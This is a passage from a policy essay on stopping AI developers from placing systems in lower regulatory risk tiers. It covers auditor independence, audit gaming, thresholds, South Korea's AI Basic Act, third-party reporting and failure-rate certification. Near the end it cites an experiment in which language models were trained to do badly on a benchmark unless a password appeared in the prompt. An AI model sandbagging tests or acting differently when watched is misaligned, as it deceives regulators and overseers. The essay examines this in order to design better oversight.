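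A regulator also needs some information to decide whom to target. Gujarat's regulator had years of inspection records, but the study found that it still had poor information on plant pollution. An authority that starts enforcing AI tiers in 2027 will have almost no such records, so its early targeting will involve a lot of guesswork.

### What carries over to AI tiers

The trial tested whether auditors reported pollution truthfully, not whether plants were in the right tier. Gujarat did have tiers, and whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, how much wastewater it produced and where that wastewater went. Makers of certain dyes, for example, needed an audit if they produced at least roughly 25,000 litres of wastewater a day. The regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed audits.

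About 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming to be exempt, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. The researchers also found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were not filing audits. Better auditors would likewise do little about New York employers or AI providers who wrongly decide that the rules don't cover them.

A back-check also depends on two people being able to measure the same thing. Parts of an AI classification allow this, since a second auditor can recalculate training compute from the logs, or run a hiring tool and see whether it produces a score. But whether a task is "preparatory", or whether a model could "significantly help" a novice build a weapon, is partly a judgement, so a second auditor's disagreement doesn't prove that the first one lied.

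The direction of the disagreements could still expose a lenient auditor. Suppose back-checkers review 40 of an auditor's classifications and disagree with ten. If both sides are honest and equally cautious, the auditor should have chosen the higher tier in about half of the ten, and the chance that it chose the lower tier in all ten is 1 in 1,024. The back-checkers might be stricter than most people, so a regulator would have to compare auditors with one another. Even then, it would learn only that an auditor leans towards low tiers. To find a false classification, it would have to look at the evidence in each case.

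Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. The trial had 42 audit firms for two regions in its first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that dedicated safety evaluators for the most capable AI models employ only a few hundred people full-time. Where auditors need time to learn a company's systems, the Gujarat researchers suggest assigning them for longer than a year. That seems sensible for AI, though it gives the auditor and the company more time to get comfortable with each other.

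### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how far anyone can rely on an audit of a frontier AI company. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
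| 2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, hardware tests | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

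They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word. At level 2, they rerun a sample of its tests and check that the model under review is the one on sale, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit at either level could therefore catch an honest or careless misclassification much more easily than a deliberate one.

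The proposal lets the audited company pay its auditor below level 3, subject to safeguards such as disclosure and limits on how much an auditor depends on one client. It bars such payment from level 3 up, but level 3 didn't yet exist in January 2026. The Gujarat results are a reason to change the payer sooner. Those auditors took routine measurements with standard equipment, and payment by the client was still enough to make much of their work worthless. Judgements about an AI model's capabilities leave an auditor more room to favour the client than a chimney reading does.

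Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern and wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They list insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator as possible payers. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence, and they cite the Gujarat trial as a rare exception. The largest developers could afford a pool. Ten audits a year at $1 million each, with two repeated in full as back-checks, would cost $12 million. But for a start-up selling hiring software, even a level 1 audit could cost more than complying with the high-risk rules.

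They also call for an independent body to inspect the auditors' work and revoke their accreditation if necessary. This would come closest to Gujarat's back-checks, provided the body repeated some of the tests and didn't just read the reports.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors' independence by who controls them. Most third-party audits of algorithms get a middling grade because the audited organisation pays. For the top grade, someone else must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access.

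The same paper raises a problem that didn't arise in Gujarat: an AI auditor may run on the same model as the system it audits and share its blind spots. Suppose a company's own checks and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the audit helps far less than it appears to.

Besides access to the model, auditors need data and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate has neglected how much of these they need. More of either might make some important audits possible even when a company won't give deeper access to its model.

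Outside evaluations of AI are currently funded in different ways. METR assessed Anthropic without a fee. According to Fortune (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access. This spares evaluators the usage fees but doesn't cover their salaries. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits, relies on donations, and The Decoder reports that the donors include employees of leading AI companies. Those employees may well want tougher scrutiny than their employers do, but a regulator couldn't rely on their donations to fund a permanent system.

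Lawmakers have started by setting rules on who may audit AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes new California laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI has endorsed a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were certified professionals too, so it also matters whether a developer can choose the most lenient auditor on the registry.

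### Firms that know when the auditor is coming

A firm that plans around the audit can still outmaneuver an honest auditor. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a performance figure 12 times, once every six months. The auditor commits to a policy first, and the firm then commits to a way of reporting. The researchers tested five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies, with 30 runs of each combination. The table gives the results when the auditor checks every third report.

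| What the firm does | Result |
|---|---|
| Always adds 5 percentage points | Caught at the first audit |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Caught, usually at the first audit |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | Caught about halfway through, on average |
| Cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 5 points | Never caught |
| Adds 5 points only when it knows there is no audit | Never caught |

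The smaller sample works because the auditor allows for chance. If the reported figure is *m* and the sample has *n* cases, the auditor flags a gap larger than

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

For a figure of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100, so a 5-point exaggeration falls within the margin only in the smaller sample. With 100 cases, auditing every report would not help, because the exaggeration would pass each time. Requiring a sample of at least 500 did catch the firm at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest provider with few users. Another policy increased the number of audits after a suspicious gap appeared, but it never formally caught the firm because each new audit used the same wide margin.

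Keeping the audit dates secret let the auditor catch a firm that behaved only when watched. When the auditor picked four of the 12 rounds at random and announced them, the firm escaped detection in every run. When the auditor kept the dates private, it caught the firm in all 30 runs, usually within the first few reports, whether the firm exaggerated every time or tried to guess the schedule.

Burnat and Davidson chose numbers that would make these tricks work, so the results show which audit rules can be exploited, but they don't measure how often real companies do so. Nobody in the simulation pays the auditor, who always knows the true figure and can't be bribed, and the firm faces no fine. The simulation therefore can't test the conflict of interest at the centre of the Gujarat trial. It does point to a weakness that the trial left in place. The back-checkers came unannounced, but even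 under the new rules the auditors arranged their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day.

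## Rules that make false classification harder

Even an honest auditor can examine only the systems that a developer submits. Lawmakers can also change the classification rules so that a false claim is harder to make, less profitable or easier to notice. In the inequality *S* > *p* × *F*, some rules reduce the saving from a lower tier (*S*). Others raise the chance of detection (*p*) or remove the excuses that keep fines (*F*) low.

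### Presuming the higher tier

A presumption determines which tier a system goes in when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an authority asks for the file on every system in the 1,000-system example, and the file is inconclusive for 20 of the 100 high-risk systems and 90 of the 900 low-risk ones. If the authority has to prove that a system is high-risk, all 110 unclear systems go in the lower tier, 20 of them wrongly. If the developer has to prove that its system is low-risk, they all go in the upper tier, 90 of them wrongly.

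The presumption therefore prevents 20 under-classifications but causes 90 over-classifications. At €250,000 each, those would cost developers €22.5 million, although some developers would presumably write better files once vagueness no longer helped them. That may be worth it for software that decides who gets a job but clearly isn't for spam filters, so a presumption suits a short list of sensitive uses.

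The effect of a presumption depends heavily on who decides whether it has been rebutted. The provider of a large model has to persuade the European Commission, whereas American agencies decide for their own systems. Nobody has checked how many of the agencies' decisions were right, so there is no direct evidence that presumptions improve accuracy.

A presumption also needs a trigger. A vendor that sells a "text-scoring tool" and never mentions hiring has nothing to rebut. Companies care how lawmakers word the trigger. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as selling mainly to recruitment departments, would be harder for a vendor to avoid by describing its product differently.

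### Publishing the reasons for a lower tier

Under New York's hiring law, only employers that accept the heavier tier publish anything, so the public can't see which employers have declared themselves exempt. Publishing every claim to a lower tier, with the reasons for it, would let customers, competitors and reporters compare those reasons with the product.

American agencies publish something close to this, and outsiders have used it to spot questionable downgrades. It is less clear whether the publicity changed any ratings.

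The extra cost should be small where the developer already has to write down its reasons, as under the EU AI Act. Companies will object that the reasons would reveal trade secrets, and some of the reasons would. But much of what an outsider needs is mundane, such as whether the software scores or ranks people, whether the recruiter sees the output before reading the application, and which industries buy it. A developer can publish this information and keep its code and training data in the confidential file.

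Publication does not expose a developer that denies having a listed use, because that developer never makes a claim to publish. It also works badly if nobody reads the entries, or if thousands of them repeat the same sentence about a "preparatory task".

### Counting related systems together

Splitting a system no longer helps a developer avoid a higher tier if the authority combines the parts before it applies the tier. Deciding which parts belong together is difficult, especially when they have different owners. For software, a rule could use the British courts' test of functional dependence and combine all modules that exchange data to reach one decision about a person, even if different companies sell them. The employer that assembles the modules would then be responsible for the result, since it may be the only party that knows what all of them do. This could be a heavy burden for a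 small employer.

Lawmakers can also make circumvention an offence, which would cover tricks they didn't foresee. Motive is hard to prove, but an example from Yew and colleagues suggests a way around this. Japan used an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. When the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in 2014, it compared the programme's design with its stated research aims and didn't need to establish officials' motives. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and an authority could assess claims to that exemption in the same way. A developer would struggle to defend a "research" system that had thousands of paying users and nobody analysing the results.

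A broad ban could also punish useful changes. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed similar plants that the rules didn't cover. Whether this defeated the law depends on whether it was meant to restrict the method or the resulting plants. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation. The offence would at least need an exception for changes that reduce the harm, such as removing employees' characteristics from shift-planning software.

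The evidence for these rules is mostly court decisions. The decisions establish that authorities can treat a split project as one project, but nobody seems to have measured whether splitting became rarer afterwards.

### Removing the cliff at the threshold

Suppose a law imposes duties costing €250,000 a year on hiring software that assesses at least 50,000 people a year. A vendor that makes €20 profit per person expects to assess 52,000. If it turns away just over 2,000 of them, it loses about €40,000 in profit but avoids the €250,000 cost, so it gains about €210,000. At the same profit per person, any vendor that would otherwise assess between 50,000 and 62,500 people would make more money by staying below the threshold.

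Now suppose the duties cost nothing at 50,000 people and rise by €5 for each additional person, reaching €250,000 at 100,000. The same vendor would pay €10,000. It would save €5 and lose €20 for each person it turned away, so no vendor would gain by shrinking.

Gradual duties do less about lying. The table shows what a vendor saves each year by reporting a figure just under 50,000.

| People actually assessed | Saving with a single threshold | Saving with gradual duties |
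|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | €250,000 | €10,000 |
| 60,000 | €250,000 | €50,000 |
| 100,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |

If the expected fine is €500,000, a 2% chance of detection is enough to deter the smallest vendor, down from 50%. The largest vendor has as much reason to lie as before, although hiding half of its business should be harder than hiding 2,000 people.

Some duties, such as registering a system, are all-or-nothing. But a regulator can vary the size of the test sample, the time between audits, or how much outside review a system gets. Three or four steps would make the jumps in a vendor's duties smaller but wouldn't remove them.

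Using several criteria helps only if any one of them is enough to put a system in the upper tier. California's heaviest duties for frontier developers apply only to those with both high training compute and high revenue, so a company can avoid them by staying low on either. In the EU, the Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier on other grounds, so a developer that trains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, is less sure of avoiding that tier.

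The numerical thresholds also need updating as models become more efficient, especially those for training compute. A fixed review date would help, though it would also let lobbyists plan their efforts around it.

Studies of factories, solar farms and hog farms provide strong evidence that sharp thresholds change what developers build. The case for gradual duties rests more on arithmetic, because the studies didn't compare them with sharp thresholds. The drawback is that more small firms have to deal with the regulator.

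### Asking the authority in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, calls its upper tier "high-impact AI". According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators must assess whether their system belongs to this tier before deployment, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an assessment if necessary. Companies can therefore get the kind of official answer that Australia's environment agency won't give landholders.

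*[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) presents the lawyer Lee Keun-woo's account of the procedure. The company first compares its use of AI with a list of areas such as energy, health care, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. It then considers how significant the system is, based on how many people it affects and how badly, how often harm might occur, what happens if it malfunctions, and how much people intervene in practice. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs is probably not significant enough to meet this second test, but software that ranks applicants probably is. A recruiter's signature on the decision is unlikely to change that if the recruiter simply copies the ranking.

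A company that is still unsure can apply to the ministry online, attaching descriptions of the product and its training data. The ministry takes a long time to answer and can extend its deadline, so Lee advises companies to allow for the wait in their launch schedules. They should also record why they concluded that a system was not high-impact, because otherwise they can't prove they did the required review.

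There is little information on how companies used the procedure in 2026. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, 212 about transparency and 249 about all other subjects, including high-impact status. The help desk only gives advice, and the ministry makes the formal decisions. The ministry doesn't seem to have published how many companies applied for confirmation, or how often its answer differed from the company's own view. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the procedure has corrected any misclassifications.

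Companies had little reason to apply quickly, because they could get an unwelcome answer and risked almost nothing by waiting. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a lender that builds its own AI to screen loan applications might argue that it provides loans rather than AI, and so falls outside the law altogether (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also thought it unclear whether the upper tier includes insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring. Lee believes that promotions and insurance underwriting could well fall within it. If the ministry published its answers to such questions without the companies' names, one ruling on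 insurance could guide the whole industry.

Official confirmation mainly helps honest companies that are unsure of their classification. It misses companies that are confidently wrong or would rather not know. Applicants can also leave out inconvenient features of their products. Still, a company that could have asked for free and didn't will find it harder to claim later that it was confused.

### What tax authorities learn from employers and banks

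The best evidence for collecting information from third parties comes from Danish income tax. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

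The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The earlier audits and the threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall.

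Audits miss some hidden income, so the true gap is probably wider. The self-employed may also differ from employees in their willingness to cheat. Still, it is hard to attribute Danish compliance purely to good character, because people who could under-declare changed their returns when the letters made them think someone might check.

Third-party reporting works in tax because an employer keeps its own payroll records and has little to gain from understating a salary. The closest equivalent for AI is a cloud company that rents out chips. It knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most training compute those chips could have supplied. In the earlier example, 4,000 chips running for 70 days could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer that declares 9.7 × 10^24 is claiming that the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, which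 is believable. If it declared half that, it would be claiming 20%, and the authority could ask why it had used such expensive hardware so inefficiently. The explanation might be innocent, because failed experiments use chips but don't count towards the EU threshold. The authority could use the cloud company's records to decide whom to question, but it would need the developer's own logs to check the answer.

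Some developers train in their own data centres, where no third party keeps a record. Others could divide the work among several cloud companies, or across so many devices that the total becomes hard to measure. Yew and colleagues point out that using many devices could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing it had crossed a threshold, and they want technical standards for counting compute in such cases. Big cloud companies have also invested in several leading developers, so they are less independent than a bank reporting interest.

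Governments have made little use of information from cloud companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Customers can help expose false classification of hiring or credit software by reporting how they use it. If an employer reports that it uses a product to rank applicants and the vendor has registered it as a document organiser, the mismatch is obvious. Such reports would also expose products that the vendor never registered. But the employer's own duties give it a reason to keep quiet, like a customer who pays a builder in cash for a discount. Authorities would probably get better answers by asking customers what the software does than which tier it belongs to.

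Neither method works on Kang's lender, because it both builds and uses the system. The only outsiders are the loan applicants, and Kang fears the lender might also conclude it doesn't have to tell them about the AI.

### Protecting people who report from inside

Sometimes only an employee knows that a developer's description of its system is false. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

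These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who sees a false compute figure might work in finance or run the data centre, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also applies only to developers that have crossed its compute threshold, so an employee who reports that the company hid this may have to prove that it crossed the threshold before the protections apply. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that the company is over the threshold.

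The AI Act is broader because it extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of any breach of the Act, including breaches by companies that sell hiring software.

Whistleblowing can expose evidence that a register never would, such as an email explaining why the sales team must stop saying "recruitment". Whistleblowing costs the state little, but people who report may lose their careers. An anonymous channel offers less protection in a start-up with ten employees, where colleagues can more easily guess who reported. There is no record yet of a whistleblower correcting an AI risk tier, so the case for these rules rests on general experience with corporate wrongdoing.

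### Combining random and targeted checks

Suppose an authority can carry out 100 checks and wants to find the 30 false declarations in the 1,000-system example. As in the earlier variant, 60 systems have registered for an exemption, 20 of them falsely, and the other ten false declarations are among 870 unlisted systems. Checking all 60 exemptions finds 20 of the 30. If the authority picks its other 40 checks at random from the unlisted systems, it will find fewer than one of the remaining ten on average.

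Those 40 checks are the only ones that provide any information about the 870, but they don't provide much. The authority would find nothing about 63% of the time, and a sample of 40 with no errors is still compatible with a miss rate of around 7%, or about 60 false declarations. The authority would need roughly 300 checks with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. One small country can't easily do that many, but the EU's 27 members could if each checked a dozen systems to a common standard.

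Targeted checks find more offenders per visit, as the Gujarat inspections showed. For AI, good targets would include systems whose marketing contradicts their registration, compute figures slightly below a threshold, and tiers that the owner lowered just before a deadline. A company that learns the criteria can avoid meeting them, which is another reason to keep some checks random.

An authority could run a cheaper experiment modeled on the Danish letters. It could write to a random half of the vendors in an industry, saying it may review their tier, and count how many in each half reclassify their products. Some vendors would move up a tier out of unnecessary caution, so the authority would need to examine a few of those changes. If it has no list of vendors, it could start by asking a sample of customers what they use.

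### Certifying a failure rate

Most of these designs try to get better answers to vague questions. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) criticize AI laws for requiring "acceptable risk" without attaching a number to it, and propose replacing part of that vagueness with a measurement.

In one scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. A tester then takes a sample of normal inputs and makes many slightly altered copies of each one. The tester uses the system's confidence in its wrong answers to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. The system passes if the average of these estimates, plus a margin for sampling error, is no higher than the authority's limit. The test does not require access to the inside of the model, so an authority could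 repeat it.

The margin comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* sampled inputs and a 1% chance of being wrong, it is

√(ln(100)/(2*n*))

Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, bringing this margin down to 1% takes about 23,000 inputs. That is feasible for most software. But Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a hypothetical automatic braking system and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation. If we read that as one failure in a billion images, the formula requires 2.3 × 10^18 images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Less conservative formulas require far fewer images, but still billions. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their bounds could cause systems that are safe enough to fail the test.

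In tests on small networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method came within 1% of it. That is reassuring if the failure rate is 5%, but not if it has to be one in a billion. The method also assumes that the system's confidence scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text for language models, the scores often did not follow one. The estimates were still close in one check (94.44% against a true 94.61%), but the formal guarantee does not hold without the bell curve.

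A more basic limitation is that the AI Act classes a hiring tool as high-risk because of its use, however rarely it fails. Levy and Perl designed the certificate mainly to show that a high-risk system meets its requirements. Lawmakers could still write a tier around it, for instance by allowing lighter duties for credit software if irrelevant changes to an application alter fewer than 1% of decisions. An authority could check that claim in a way that it can't check whether a task is "preparatory". But the certificate doesn't cover fairness, so software could meet the threshold and still be consistently unfair.

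Developers would find ways to game this too. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit the bell curve, and marking the excluded inputs as uncertified. A developer could use the same step to leave out the hard cases, much as a vendor narrows a product's stated purpose. A model might also behave differently when tested. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to do badly on a benchmark unless the prompt contained a password. They compare this to the devices that lowered Volkswagen cars' emissions during testing. The authority would have to choose the inputs itself and keep them secret.

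### The burden on firms and regulators

Small firms have the strongest complaint, because much of the work costs the same regardless of company size. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of developing an affected system. Exempting small firms would help them but would also give companies another threshold to stay below. It seems better to make honest classification cheap, with a short factual form and a free official answer.

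In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the technology think tank ITIF objects that the Korean law's broad definitions "sweep in ordinary tools" and that the law burdens firms with reporting instead of judging how their products perform. ITIF wrote this before the law took effect, and the significance test should exclude some of those tools. Putting harmless systems in the upper tier still burdens firms, and it also takes up regulators' time because they have to review each one. Kang says some Korean companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but don't meet the legal definition. This suggests that two tiers are too few even for some of the firms that have to comply.

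A shortage of staff at regulators may be the tightest constraint. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*, reports that all eight employees who handle high-impact AI at South Korea's National Information Society Agency also have other duties. In its plan, the agency puts this work at around 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to about two and a half full-time posts. The agency's head told parliament he would consider hiring more.

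A small regulator can't rule on every claim to a lower tier, so a strict presumption or a popular confirmation service would soon create a backlog. Requiring developers to publish their reasons and letting third parties report misclassification takes less of the regulator's time, because outsiders would spot many of the false claims. These measures are probably the better place to start, with official rulings reserved for the few most sensitive uses.

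In the table, "strong" means researchers measured an effect with an experiment or a large data set, and "moderate" means there are documented cases but no measured effect. All the strong evidence comes from outside AI.

| Manoeuvre or error | Designs most likely to help | Evidence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the stated purpose | Published reasons, customers' reports | Moderate for publication, strong for third-party reports in Danish tax | A description on which vendor and customer agree |
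| Relying on vague evidence | Presumption of the higher tier, with an official deciding on exits | Weak | Systems that never trigger the presumption |
| Splitting | Adding related systems together, an offence of circumvention | Moderate, from court cases | Unrelated firms acting separately |
| Sizing below a threshold | Gradual duties, alternative criteria | Strong that cliffs cause bunching, weak that gradual duties cure it | Large false reductions |
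| Understating a figure | Cloud records, whistleblowers | Strong for third-party reports in Danish tax, untested for compute | Training in a developer's own data centre |
| Not declaring | Customers' reports, random checks | Strong for third-party reports in Danish tax, untested for AI | Systems that a company builds for itself |
| Understating a failure rate | Statistical certification with secret inputs | Weak, tested mainly on small networks | Unfair or unfamiliar cases outside the test |
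| Honest mistake | Official confirmation | Weak, with no published outcomes from South Korea | Companies that are wrongly sure of their tier |
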